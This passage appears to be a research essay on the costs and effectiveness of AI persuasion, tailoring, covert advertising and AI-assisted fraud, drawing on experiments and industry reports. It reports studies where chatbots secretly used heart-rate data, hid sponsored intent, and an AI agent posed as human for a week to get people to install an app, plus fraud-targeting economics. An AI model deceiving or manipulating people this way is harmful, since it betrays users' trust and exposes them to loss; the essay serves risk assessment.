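Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, suggest why knowing the listener may add so little. This is the current version of the study that compared AI with professional fundraisers. On British policy issues, the AI systems moved people by about 14 points. Elite competitive debaters, who had researched the issues in advance, moved them by 8.3 points. The debaters then spent about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, after which they moved people by 9.7 points.

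The human and AI persuaders were all talking to strangers, but the AI could say much more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

The restriction also cut the number of checkable claims the AI made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in the groups' persuasiveness. The restriction changed speed and length too, so it doesn't isolate the effect of claims. But when the researchers included the numbers of claims and words in the same statistical model, the number of claims had the stronger association with persuasion.

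One explanation that Hackenburg and colleagues consider is that people who hear more claims are more likely to hear the one that persuades them. If so, a chatbot that can make 37 arguments has much less need to guess which will work than a persuader with time for only one. Making more arguments would not help where the approaches are incompatible, since a chatbot can't be both blunt and reassuring in the same sentence.

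The British experiments of 2025 fit this explanation. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best of the eight strategies tested. Two strategies that depend on the listener did worse than simply telling the model to persuade. One appealed to the audience's moral values, and the other drew out the person's views at length before arguing. Such tailoring may take up space that the model could have used for more facts.

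Messages can persuade even when some of the facts in them are false. In the same experiments, telling a recent version of GPT-4o to use facts reduced the share of its claims that were accurate from 78 to 62 per cent. In the 2026 study, people's sense that the persuader had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but became no more persuasive. Falsehood therefore does not seem to make the messages persuasive, but people can still be misled at scale without any tailoring.

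### The most that tailoring could add

A small gain has two possible explanations. Systems may be bad at predicting what works on each person, or people may not differ much in what works on them. A simple formula separates the two:

gain = r × t × m

Suppose a system can choose among K messages that are equally persuasive on average, but each works somewhat better or worse than average on any one person. The standard deviation of these personal differences is t points. A system that predicted them perfectly would always choose the message that works best on that person. If the differences follow a bell curve, this would add m × t points on average, where m is the expected maximum of K random draws from a standard normal distribution. Real predictions are imperfect, which reduces the average gain to r × m × t points, where r is the correlation between predicted and actual differences.

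For eight messages, m is 1.42. More choice helps surprisingly little, because m rises only to 1.87 for 20 messages and 2.51 for 100. With eight messages, the gains are:

| Differences between people | r = 0.15 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0.3 points | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| t = 2 points | 0.43 | 1.42 | 2.84 |

The 0.43-point gain in the British experiments fits both the top right and the bottom left of this table. If t is 2 and r is 0.15, tailoring has captured little of the possible gain, and better profiles could multiply it more than sixfold. If t is 0.3 and r is already 1, even years of recorded conversations would add nothing, because better optimisation can raise r but not t.

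The formula gives a ceiling because it assumes that all messages are equally good on average. When one is better, tailoring adds less over sending everyone that message. With two equally good messages, a t of 2 and perfect prediction, choosing between them for each person gains 1.13 points. If one message is better by 2.29 points on average, as the instruction to use facts was, the gain over sending everyone that message is only 0.33 points. But the formula can understate what tailoring does to a small minority with extreme reactions, since a bell curve assumes there are few such people.

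Researchers disagree about how much tailoring adds to persuasion. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, the journal version of Salvi and colleagues' study, notes that most scholars accept that targeting works, though critics dispute whether groups respond differently to the same message. Other trials do not settle the question. Kaptein and Eckles found differences in how students responded that lasted from week to week, but most patients in Lauffenburger and colleagues' trial responded equally well to every kind of message.

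The British experiments cannot separate r from t, because that requires trying several approaches on the same person, repeatedly and at random. The later methods used far more personal facts than the first, yet the gain stayed about the same. If people differed widely and poor data were the only obstacle, richer profiles should have increased the gain. But the added facts were mostly demographic and political, and may reveal little about how someone responds to an argument. A small t still seems more likely for arguments about public policy, though the evidence is thin.

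Any value of t also applies only to one decision and one set of messages. Facts about a railway may persuade most people to a similar degree, whereas fear of loneliness or of losing a job will move some people strongly and barely affect others. Switching from policy arguments to private fears might therefore give a manipulator a much larger t, even though optimisation could not have raised t for the policy arguments.

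### What the experiments left out

The experiments tested much less tailoring than a chatbot company could do. Caffier and colleagues sorted people into 24 groups by four characteristics. The most detailed profile in the British experiments contained only one written explanation and ten short answers. Most of the experiments lasted a single session, and none of the systems learned from what had worked on the same person before.

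The tests took place under better conditions than an outsider would have, because the participants supplied accurate, current facts about themselves and the researchers paid them to take part. A political campaign that relies on a data broker would have worse data and a less attentive audience, so with the same methods it should expect a gain below 0.43 points.

Almost all of these experiments also tested open argument rather than manipulation. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), whose title states its main conclusion, is an exception. In that experiment, 233 people discussed financial or emotional decisions with one of three AI agents: a neutral one, a manipulative one, or a manipulative one equipped with a set of strategies. In one comparison, only 13.2 per cent of people who had talked to the simpler manipulative agent reported signs of influence, such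 as a sense that it had an ulterior motive, against 28.9 per cent of those who had talked to the agent with strategies.

The experiment is evidence that manipulation can work, but it does not show how much knowledge of the individual contributes. Measuring that would require comparing a manipulative agent that adapts to each person with one that uses the same tactics on everyone. Even with that comparison, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference, because its 233 participants were split into six groups of about 39.

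*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing hidden tailoring. Twenty-four people in virtual-reality headsets debated a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot that argued against opinions they already held. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received the person's heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. Participants learned about this only halfway through.

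While the sensing was secret, participants rated the adaptive chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale. Across all conversations, sensing was associated with an extra shift of 0.57 points towards the chatbot's position, also on a seven-point scale. Participants moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without.

A shift of 0.57 points would equal about 9.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. That is 22 times the gain from tailoring in the British experiments, and about as large as the whole effect of an average conversation there. But the result comes from only 24 people, and the interval runs from 1 to 18 points on that scale, so the true effect could be small.

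The chatbot may not have needed the signals to gain this advantage. When sensing was on, it asked fewer questions and made more assertions, which might have persuaded anyone. An earlier test suggests that the signals did affect its replies, because judges rarely saw it adapt to emotion when it had the instructions but no data. The judges could not tell whether it had read the emotions correctly. To find out whether matching the signals to the individual mattered, the researchers would have needed to give the chatbot another person's heartbeat data, much as Caffier and colleagues gave readers posts written for someone else.

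After the researchers told participants about the sensing, its advantage in the persuasiveness ratings fell to 0.33 points, but they found no clear change in how far it shifted opinions. Even after learning of the sensing, one participant "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". Since everyone learned of it at the same stage, the drop may also reflect tiredness or familiarity.

### How long the effects last

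The effect of a conversation with an AI on people's attitudes fades over time. In the British experiments of 2025, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points by September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. In the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

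Some effects may last longer. Caffier and colleagues cite an experiment in which personalised conversations with 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories reduced their conviction by about 20 per cent, and the reduction lasted two months.

The follow-ups did not measure the gain from tailoring separately. If it fades at the same rate as the rest of the effect, the 0.43-point gain would shrink to about 0.17 points after a month and 0.06 after five to ten months. At that rate, a campaign that reached voters once, in the spring, would retain almost none of the gain by an autumn election.

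A company whose users return every day can repeat the conversation before the effect fades. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repetition would sustain the effect or increase it. However, a single conversation is enough when the persuader needs only one decision that is hard to reverse, such as a bank transfer to a fraudster, even if the victim has changed her mind by the following month.

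## What it costs to reach people and talk to them

The third and fourth premises of the objection from cost are about talking to people and getting their attention. Language models have made it very cheap to talk to people, but anyone who has to buy attention still pays a lot for it.

### The price of a conversation

Companies that sell access to their models charge by the token, and charge several times more for text the model writes than for text it reads. A chatbot rereads its instructions and the conversation before each reply. If it has 1,000 tokens of instructions and writes seven replies totalling 1,000 tokens (about 750 words), while the person types 100 tokens in all, the model reads about 10,400 tokens. The table applies to this exchange OpenAI's listed prices for two of its GPT-6 models, and the price that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) gives for its newer flagship,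 GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Model | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written | Cost of the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | 0.15 cents |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 | 3.1 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | 12 cents |

Some models reason at length before they answer, which would add to these costs. OpenAI's discounts for rereading the same text would reduce them. A person paid $20 an hour costs $3 for a nine-minute conversation, the average length in the British experiments, and more if they have to wait between conversations. The $3 is about 24 times the cost with Astra and nearly 2,000 times the cost with Luna.

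The saving was less obvious a few years ago, when some researchers argued that propagandists already paid their writers so little that a model might not save them money. In 2023 Micah Musser tested this in a cost model, which he summarised for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. He compared paying people to write tweets with paying them to check tweets that a language model had written. If nobody detects the operation, each usable tweet from the model costs:

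(inference cost + wage × time to check one tweet) ÷ share of tweets that are usable

If computing costs almost nothing and checking a tweet takes a quarter as long as writing one, the model breaks even when one tweet in four is usable, because checking four tweets to find a good one takes a worker as long as writing one. Musser didn't know the true wages or speeds, so he drew them at random from plausible ranges 10,000 times. On average, the model broke even when about 25 per cent of its tweets were usable. If 75 per cent were usable, a campaign of ten million tweets would save over $3 million, or about 30 cents per tweet.

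Musser also estimated how much a model's owner could deter propagandists by monitoring for misuse. The $3 million saving would disappear if each tweet had a 10 per cent chance of being detected and each detection gave the propagandist about an hour of extra work. He thought that level of detection would be extremely hard to achieve. A 1 per cent chance might be enough to make propagandists switch to an open model they could run themselves.

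His figures are now mainly of historical interest. They include wages for a worker who checks every message, but nobody checks a chatbot's replies during a live conversation, so that cost disappears too. They also leave out the cost of getting anyone to read the tweets, the bottleneck that Simon, Altay and Mercier described.

### What outsiders pay for attention

The best evidence on what it costs to reach people comes from Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They ran two experiments to measure how persuasive a chatbot is once someone is talking to it, then three small trials to measure what it costs to start the conversation. The experiments involved 10,417 Americans from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

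In the first experiment, some participants watched a three-minute video in which a teacher argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower fees that state colleges charge local residents. Others discussed the same policy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The teacher and the chatbot each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and the effect was about 5 points five weeks later. Whether the chatbot told people that it was human or an AI made no measurable difference.

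The second experiment replaced the teacher with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds and used a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It covered immigration, the minimum wage and transgender people's use of public toilets. Across the three issues, the chatbot and the advertisements won over almost exactly the same share of people, though the advertisements moved people slightly further on a five-point scale.

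The chatbot had instructions to respond to people's concerns but had no profiles of the people themselves, so both experiments measured untailored conversation. To estimate the cost of such conversations, Chen and colleagues first bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot. They then offered $1 for a conversation, and finally calculated the cost of recruiting people through Prolific.

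| Method | Spending on recruitment | Conversations | Cost per conversation, including inference | Cost per persuaded person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta | $199.74 | 55 | $3.68 | $74 |
| Advertisements on Meta offering $1 | $264.35 | 102 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | Not a separate trial purchase | Not applicable | $2.39 | $48 |

The last column assumes that 5% of people change their minds and still hold the new view about a month later. For the first method, this gives $3.68 ÷ 0.05, or about $74 per persuaded person. Inference accounts for only 5 cents of the $3.68, so free computing would reduce the cost per persuaded person by just $1. The sceptics are therefore right that cheaper models barely help outsiders, who have to pay $3.63 to start each conversation.

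*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports almost the same range, $48 to $75, from the journal version published this year. But these estimates are probably too low. Chen and colleagues counted a conversation if the person made at least one statement, whereas the typical participant in their experiments took four turns. In the trial that offered $1, only 73 of the 102 people made a second statement. Counting only those 73 raises the cost per persuaded person from $53 to $73. The transcripts also suggested that people from Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came through Meta, and nobody measured whether the Meta users changed their minds.

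Chen and colleagues describe their result as a cost per vote, although they measured support for policies. Someone who comes to favour lower college fees for immigrants may still vote for the party that opposes that policy.

The Meta advertisement that produced the 73 longer conversations reached 8,253 people, so fewer than one in a hundred responded and kept talking. Chen and colleagues calculate that reaching 130 million Americans, about half of all adults, would yield 1.1 million such conversations and persuade 57,000 people. At the trial's prices, this would cost about $4 million. They say 57,000 may be an upper limit, because the advertisements came from a university, and people tend to trust universities more than other senders. Recruiting through Prolific is cheaper, but it has only about 110,000 active American users, enough to persuade 5,500 people.

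Numbers this small could still matter in a very close election. A margin of 537 votes in Florida decided the 2000 presidential election. The state has about 7 per cent of America's adults, so it would account for roughly 4,000 of the 57,000. But the campaign would have to turn a view about a policy into a vote, which is much harder.

### The comparison with video advertisements

Chen and colleagues estimate that conventional video advertisements cost $100 per persuaded person, which makes the chatbot look cheaper. This comparison depends on how much of the effect in an experiment survives outside it. They asked 12 academics and campaign professionals, whose median answer for video advertisements was 14 per cent. The lowest answer was 1 per cent and the highest 60 per cent. Chen and colleagues used the lowest, which cuts the lasting effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05. They also assumed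 a price of $50 per thousand views, or 5 cents each, based on what campaign professionals said they had paid in 2024:

$0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100

Google's own figures put the price between $2.70 and $8.10 per thousand views. The choice of assumptions changes the result enormously:

| Share of the experimental effect that survives | Cost per persuaded person at $50 per thousand views | Cost at Google's prices |
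|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $5.40 to $16.20 |
| 14% | $7 | $0.39 to $1.16 |
| 60% | $1.67 | $0.09 to $0.27 |

If the median expert is right, video advertisements cost about a tenth as much as chatbots whose users are recruited through Meta. Chen and colleagues had a reason to choose the lowest answer, since field experiments usually find that campaign advertising has very little effect. If a single view persuaded 0.7% of people for a month, campaigns that show each voter hundreds of advertisements would easily swing elections.

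But they assumed that the chatbot keeps its full effect outside the experiment. If it kept only 14 per cent, persuading each person would cost over $500. It may be reasonable to treat chatbots and advertisements differently, because people who click on an invitation to discuss politics have chosen to engage, unlike people who see an advertisement while waiting for a video to start. But people who enjoy arguing with a chatbot may also be unusually hard to convince. The trials show that an outsider pays roughly $2.40 to $3.70 for a conversation, but not that chatbots change minds more cheaply than advertisements.

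Newer models have a clearer advantage over campaign advertisements once the conversation has started. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models released in 2025 on 19,145 people. In the experiment that included a campaign advertisement, conversations with AI raised support for the college-fees policy by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for the advertisement. On the minimum wage, the increases were 13.6 points for AI and 5.9 for an advertisement. The minimum-wage comparison is less reliable because a technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the advertisement, so the researchers took the 5.9 figure from their earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants.

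The newer chatbots also wrote more, typically 614 words per conversation, compared with 258 to 281 in the earlier experiments. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' suggestion that the amount of information matters. However, telling the models to rely on information did not make them more persuasive overall, and it made GPT-4.1 clearly less persuasive.

These effects were immediate, and nobody knows whether they would last as well as the older ones. If they did, a 50% larger effect would reduce the $74 for the first Meta trial to about $49, nearly all of which would still be spent on getting people's attention.

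### Companies whose users come to them

The owner of a popular chatbot doesn't have to invite people to talk to it. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that more than 1 billion people use ChatGPT each week. Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* (2026) cites New Street Research's estimate that ChatGPT will handle 45.9 billion commercial chats in 2026. That is about 126 million a day, over 100 times as many conversations as Chen and colleagues would expect from advertising to half of America's adults.

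If reaching people costs nothing, the same 5-cent conversation with the same 5-point effect costs $0.05 ÷ 0.05, or $1, per changed decision. The cost may be even lower for a company that is already paying for a conversation the user wanted, since steering it would take only some extra instructions and perhaps a few more sentences. But the 5-point effect came from people who had agreed to discuss a policy. Someone who wants a recipe will not read through an argument about college fees, so the company would have to work its influence into the help it gives.

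Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, tested how people react when a chatbot puts personalised advertising in its replies. They had 179 Americans use a chatbot for everyday tasks such as planning meals and drafting a cover letter. One group used an ordinary version. In the other two groups, the chatbot inferred each person's interests, personality and demographics from the conversation, then worked suitable products into its replies. One of these groups saw a small "Sponsored" link next to such replies, and the other saw no disclosure.

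Most people in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link missed it. People rated the chatbot with undisclosed advertisements as more credible and helpful than the ad-free one. After the researchers brought up advertising, participants called the practice manipulative and intrusive.

The experiment shows that people can easily miss advertising inside a reply, but it doesn't show what effect the profile had, because no group received untailored advertisements. It also didn't measure purchases, and only seven people clicked on any link in the chatbot's replies. The chatbot mentioned products an average of nearly eight times per conversation, probably far more often than a company would choose, which should have made the advertising easier to notice.

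*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured people's choices instead. In it, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search engine or one of five recent models. The researchers had picked one book in five at random to be "sponsored", so these books were no better than the others.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Share of people who chose one |
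|---|---|
| Search engine listed them near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people while hiding its intent | 40.7% |

Active persuasion therefore changed about 34 choices in every 100, compared with showing the sponsored books first. At 5 cents a conversation, each changed choice would cost about 15 cents. Hiding the intent made the persuasion less effective but harder to detect. Fewer than 15 per cent of people in that group said they had noticed any bias.

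Few decisions are easier to influence than a choice between similar books. Participants could exchange their book for $1, and only about a third kept it. That share did not rise significantly when the chatbot was persuasive, so the chatbot changed which book people chose without making them value it more. If people kept sponsored books as often as other books, the cost per sponsored book kept would be about 42 cents. The experiment doesn't show how many people a chatbot could talk into a large purchase, or into one they hadn't been planning.

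An outsider who advertises on ChatGPT pays much more and gets much less. *OpenAI introduces cost-per-click ads in ChatGPT amid declining CPM rates* (The Tech Portal, 2026) reported bids of $3 to $5 per click in April. *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* (Rijo, 2026) describes a working paper by Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze based on data from online shops. The largest advertiser whose costs are publicly known paid $1.72 per click. According to Digiday, 0.37 per cent of visits to American shops from these advertisements ended in a purchase. These two figures imply a cost of about $465 per sale, and some of those customers would have bought the product anyway.

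An advertiser's card appears below ChatGPT's answer, and the advertiser cannot influence the answer. The company that runs the chatbot could change the answer, but the major companies' published policies do not describe doing so for advertisers. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares these policies as of May. Anthropic said Claude would carry no advertisements. Microsoft used the whole conversation to choose Copilot's advertisements and added an "ad voice" to explain how they related to it.

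### What manipulation could cost a company

A company that manipulates its users risks losing them, which takes the place of the reach cost that outsiders pay:

cost per changed decision = (extra computing + share of users lost × value of a user) ÷ share of people changed

Rijo reports that a free ChatGPT user costs OpenAI about $5 a year in inference and brings in about $1 in advertising, while the company's projections for 2030 imply about $40. Suppose a user is worth $40, steering a conversation changes 5 decisions in 100, and the extra computing costs almost nothing. Each changed decision then costs the company 80 cents if steering drives away one in 1,000 of the people steered, and $8 if it drives away one in 100.

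Users who don't notice manipulation have no reason to leave over it, so a company that conceals it can limit the loss of users until a journalist or former employee reveals it. The company could then lose many users at once, including people it had never tried to manipulate. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* describes preserving people's trust as one aim of OpenAI's advertising. OpenAI has a commercial reason to pursue that aim, but the gap between $1 and $5 is also a reason to seek more income from each user.

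### When a small gain from tailoring pays

Tailoring adds little to persuasion in the largest experiments, but it can still be worthwhile for a company because it costs very little. Suppose it adds 1 cent to the cost of each conversation and changes the decisions of 4 more people in every 1,000. Tailoring 1,000 conversations then costs $10, or $2.50 for each additional changed decision. That would be worth paying to keep a customer on a $20 monthly subscription, but not to earn a small commission on a book.

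One cent per person is a realistic price if the company already has the profile, because GPT-6 Sol could read a 581-token summary like the one in PRISM-X before each of seven replies for about 0.8 cents. An outsider might have to buy the information. At 12 cents per person, the lowest price the Duke researchers paid for military records, the same gain would cost $30 per additional person persuaded. This is still less than the $74 it costs to persuade one more person by recruiting more people through Meta, but a broker's file would probably produce a smaller gain than the company's own records.

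The figure of 0.4 people in 100 is an assumption, although it resembles the 0.43 points that tailoring added in the British experiments. Those were points on a 100-point scale of agreement, not people who changed a decision. If everyone moves from 30 to 30.43 and people act only when they pass 50, nobody does anything differently. The number of people who change depends on how many were already close to acting:

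people changed per 100 ≈ shift in points × percentage of people per point near the threshold

If people are spread evenly across the scale, with 1 per cent at each point, a shift of 0.43 points moves 0.43 people in 100 across the threshold. At 1 cent per conversation, each person who crosses it costs about $2.30. For a large or unusual purchase, only 0.1 per cent of people might be at each point near the threshold. The same shift would then move 0.043 people in 100 across it, at a cost of about $23 each.

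A company can find out which of these describes its own users. By the sample-size formula, distinguishing a success rate of 5.4 per cent from one of 5 per cent takes about 49,000 conversations of each kind. At 5 cents per conversation, the test costs about $5,000, and a company with hundreds of millions of users could finish it within a day. An outsider who recruits people at $3.68 each would have to spend about $360,000 to find out whether tailoring had helped.

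## Fraud, where manipulating one person at a time already pays

Fraudsters also have to pay to reach strangers, but they made money by manipulating people one at a time long before language models existed. This is profitable because one victim may hand over thousands of dollars.

A well-documented example is romance-baiting, in which a scammer poses for weeks as a friend or lover, then steers the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked inside such operations in Southeast Asia. Most were trafficking victims whom criminal syndicates had forced to do the work. Each worker follows scripts and keeps up dozens of conversations at once. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent of the staff found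 targets and won their trust, while the rest managed the business and took the money.

These syndicates were therefore already paying the costs that supposedly make individual manipulation impractical. They keep those costs down by screening their targets. Early in the conversation, workers ask about the person's job, family and investing experience, and drop anyone who seems poor, sceptical or slow to reply.

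### When a target is worth pursuing

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, explains the economics of choosing targets. Suppose a fraudster loses C on each person who pays nothing and makes a net gain of G on each person who pays. If a share d of people would pay, pursuing everyone is profitable when:

d > C ÷ (G + C)

In fraud, G + C is the amount the victim pays, so the threshold is the cost of one attempt divided by that amount. If each victim pays $2,000 and each attempt costs $20 in labour, at least 1 target in 100 has to pay. If software cuts the labour cost to 20 cents, the threshold falls to 1 in 10,000.

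This also explains why fraudsters can afford to advertise. Chen and colleagues spent $3.63 on advertising for each political conversation they started on Meta's platforms. A fraudster who paid that much, plus 20 cents for the conversation itself, would break even if about 1 person in 520 handed over $2,000.

Fraudsters don't have to pursue everyone, because some people look more promising than others. Herley assumes that they give each person a score and stop where the likely losses start to exceed the likely gains. Suppose 100 people in a population of a million would pay $2,000, and the score ranks a random payer above a random non-payer 90 per cent of the time. With one of the curves Herley uses, the most profitable strategy is:

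| Labour per target | People pursued | Payers among them | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | About 300 | 5 | About $4,500 |
| $0.20 | About 182,000 | 82 | About $127,000 |

At $20 per target, 95 of the 100 potential victims escape because they are too hard to tell apart from everyone else. At 20 cents, only 18 do. Cheap labour therefore exposes people who were previously safe because targeting them looked unprofitable. It also makes smaller thefts worthwhile. If 1 target in 100 pays, a fraudster who spends $20 per target must take $2,000 from each victim to break even, while one who spends 20 cents needs only $20.

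Language barriers once protected some people from fraud too, but the workers Gressel and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT to write to targets in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish and other languages.

Herley's model may also explain why so many scam emails tell absurd stories. In an online catalogue of such emails, 51 per cent named Nigeria as the source of the money, although many people associate the country with this scam. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but answering replies takes work. An absurd story puts off people who would otherwise reply and later see through the scam, so the fraudster spends his time on the most credulous.

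Suppose an absurd email draws 100 replies and 5 victims, a plausible one draws 5,000 replies and 15 victims, and each victim loses $2,000. If each reply costs the scammer $20 in labour, the absurd email makes $8,000 and the plausible one loses $70,000. At 20 cents per reply, the absurd email makes about $10,000 and the plausible one $29,000. When conversation is this cheap, scammers no longer have a reason to put off sceptics with an absurd story, so people can no longer count on a scam looking ridiculous.

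Herley had no data on who replied or paid, so his explanation of the Nigerian emails is a conjecture. Scammers may instead be copying one another. But labour costs affect which targets scammers choose, whether or not he is right about those emails.

Two of the obstacles Herley describes also shrink as conversation gets cheaper. A fraudster needs many examples of victims to learn how to recognise them, and he can't collect those examples if each failed attempt costs $20. Herley also recommended that people waste fraudsters' time by pretending to fall for the scam. This works because the fraudster must answer every message himself, so it hardly affects one whose software answers for a few cents.

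### Emails researched by a machine

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested AI spear phishing on 101 people, recruited mainly through universities. Spear phishing means sending someone a deceptive email tailored to them, usually to make them click a link. The participants had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails and did not know that the researchers would record their clicks. For half of them, an AI tool searched the web, compiled a profile and wrote an individual email.

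| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, lightly adapted | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

The tool found accurate and useful information about 88 per cent of its targets and researched the wrong person in 4 per cent of cases. It cost about 4 cents per email. When the researchers did the same work by hand for four targets, each one took 34 minutes.

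The experiment is good evidence that AI can write deceptive emails cheaply, but weak evidence that tailoring them to individuals wins more clicks. The human experts sent everyone in their group the same email, which invited students of any subject to join a research project. It drew as many clicks as the AI emails about each person's own interests. When participants explained their reactions, about 40 per cent in the AI groups said personalisation had made them trust the email, compared with about 20 per cent in the expert group. But with only about 25 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points in click rates.

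Heiding and colleagues also estimated the profits. They assumed that a successful attack earns $136 and that 2.35 per cent of clicks lead to a payment, a rate they borrowed from legitimate online marketing. At a 54 per cent click rate, each email then earns about $1.73 on average. An email that takes an expert half an hour costs $2.74 in labour even at average Russian wages, so it loses money. The automated email costs about 14 cents, including a minute of human time. Building the tool would cost about $16,000 in labour, which the fraudster would recover after 10,213 emails.

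This comparison favours AI too much, because it counts half an hour of expert time for every recipient, although the experts wrote only one email for the whole group. If 25 people receive the same email, the expert's time costs 11 cents per person and the profit is about the same as with AI. Automation is more valuable when targets have too little in common for one email to suit them all. Heiding and colleagues doubt that the experts' email would work on a larger and more varied audience. They also measured only clicks, and nobody lost any money, so the conversion rate is a guess.

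### A week of conversation with an AI

A romance scam depends on a relationship, whereas a scam email has to deceive someone for only a minute. Gressel and colleagues tested whether an AI system could build such a relationship. They told 22 people that they would be texting two strangers for a study of online relationships. One of the strangers was an AI agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and was instructed to pose as human. Participants were asked to text each partner for at least 15 minutes a day for a week. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment platform that a real scammer would promote.

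Ten participants (46 per cent) installed the app that the AI recommended, and four (18 per cent) installed the one that the person recommended. Participants also reported trusting the AI more than the person (p = 0.007) and sent it most of their messages. Some briefly suspected that it was a machine, but nearly all of them accepted its explanations.

The human partners came from the lead researcher's university and had six hours of training, but they were not experienced scammers, and they took part as one of their regular work duties. The AI recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle game, which could explain some of the gap of only six people. Participants had also agreed to talk every day, so the experiment doesn't show whether the AI could have kept a stranger's attention. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings. The result does show that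 a model available in early 2025 could keep up a false friendship for a week.

The study doesn't show how much adapting to each person helped the AI. The AI remembered what participants had told it and showed interest in their lives, but the researchers did not compare it with an equally friendly AI that kept no memory from one day to the next.

Syndicates had not automated the whole process when Gressel and colleagues interviewed 34 of their workers from late 2024 onwards. All 34 described using ChatGPT daily, mostly to translate messages, improve their style and draft replies. Fewer than 35 per cent described early trials of automation. Insiders said cost was the main barrier, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a model.

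That is surprising given that a short conversation costs a few cents, but a romance scam can last for weeks, and the model has to reread the history before each reply. If it sends 100 messages a day for 30 days and reads 10,000 tokens each time, it would read 30 million tokens in total. At OpenAI's listed prices, that costs $3 with GPT-6 Luna and $60 with GPT-6 Sol. If a trafficked worker costs a syndicate $600 a month and handles 30 conversations, each conversation costs $20, so Luna would be cheaper than forced labour but Sol, the better model, would not. Most targets drop out early, though, so the average cost per target would be much lower with either model. Both models are also newer than the interviews.

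### What AI companies have found

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a more automated operation. A network that very likely operated from Cambodia bought social media advertisements promoting a fake dating agency to young men in Indonesia. The advertisements led to an AI chatbot that posed as a receptionist. Human scammers then took over and, with ChatGPT's help, pressed the men for ever larger payments. OpenAI thinks the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but it based this mainly on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT and couldn't verify their claims.

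In July, OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) described another Cambodian network that combined investment, romance, gambling and impersonation scams. The Record's *OpenAI* adds that the network used ChatGPT to write fake job advertisements aimed at people in India, and links the advertisements to human trafficking. If the network was still luring people in to work, AI had not replaced its workforce.

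Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also reports scams and fraud, among seven kinds of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. But a company can report only the misuse it detects on its own service, so none of these reports shows how much fraud involves AI.

### How much of the loss involves AI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), the main source of American figures, lists $8.6 billion in reported losses from investment fraud in 2025 and $929 million from confidence and romance fraud. Since romance-baiting ends in a fake investment, some of its victims probably appear under investment fraud. According to AARP, people aged 60 and over reported $7.7 billion in losses from internet crime of all kinds.

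IC3's report for 2025 was the first to have a section on AI. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) gives 22,364 AI-related complaints out of more than a million. The AI-related complaints accounted for $893 million of the $20.877 billion in total losses, or about 4 per cent. The average loss was about $40,000 per AI-related complaint, compared with about $21,000 for all complaints.

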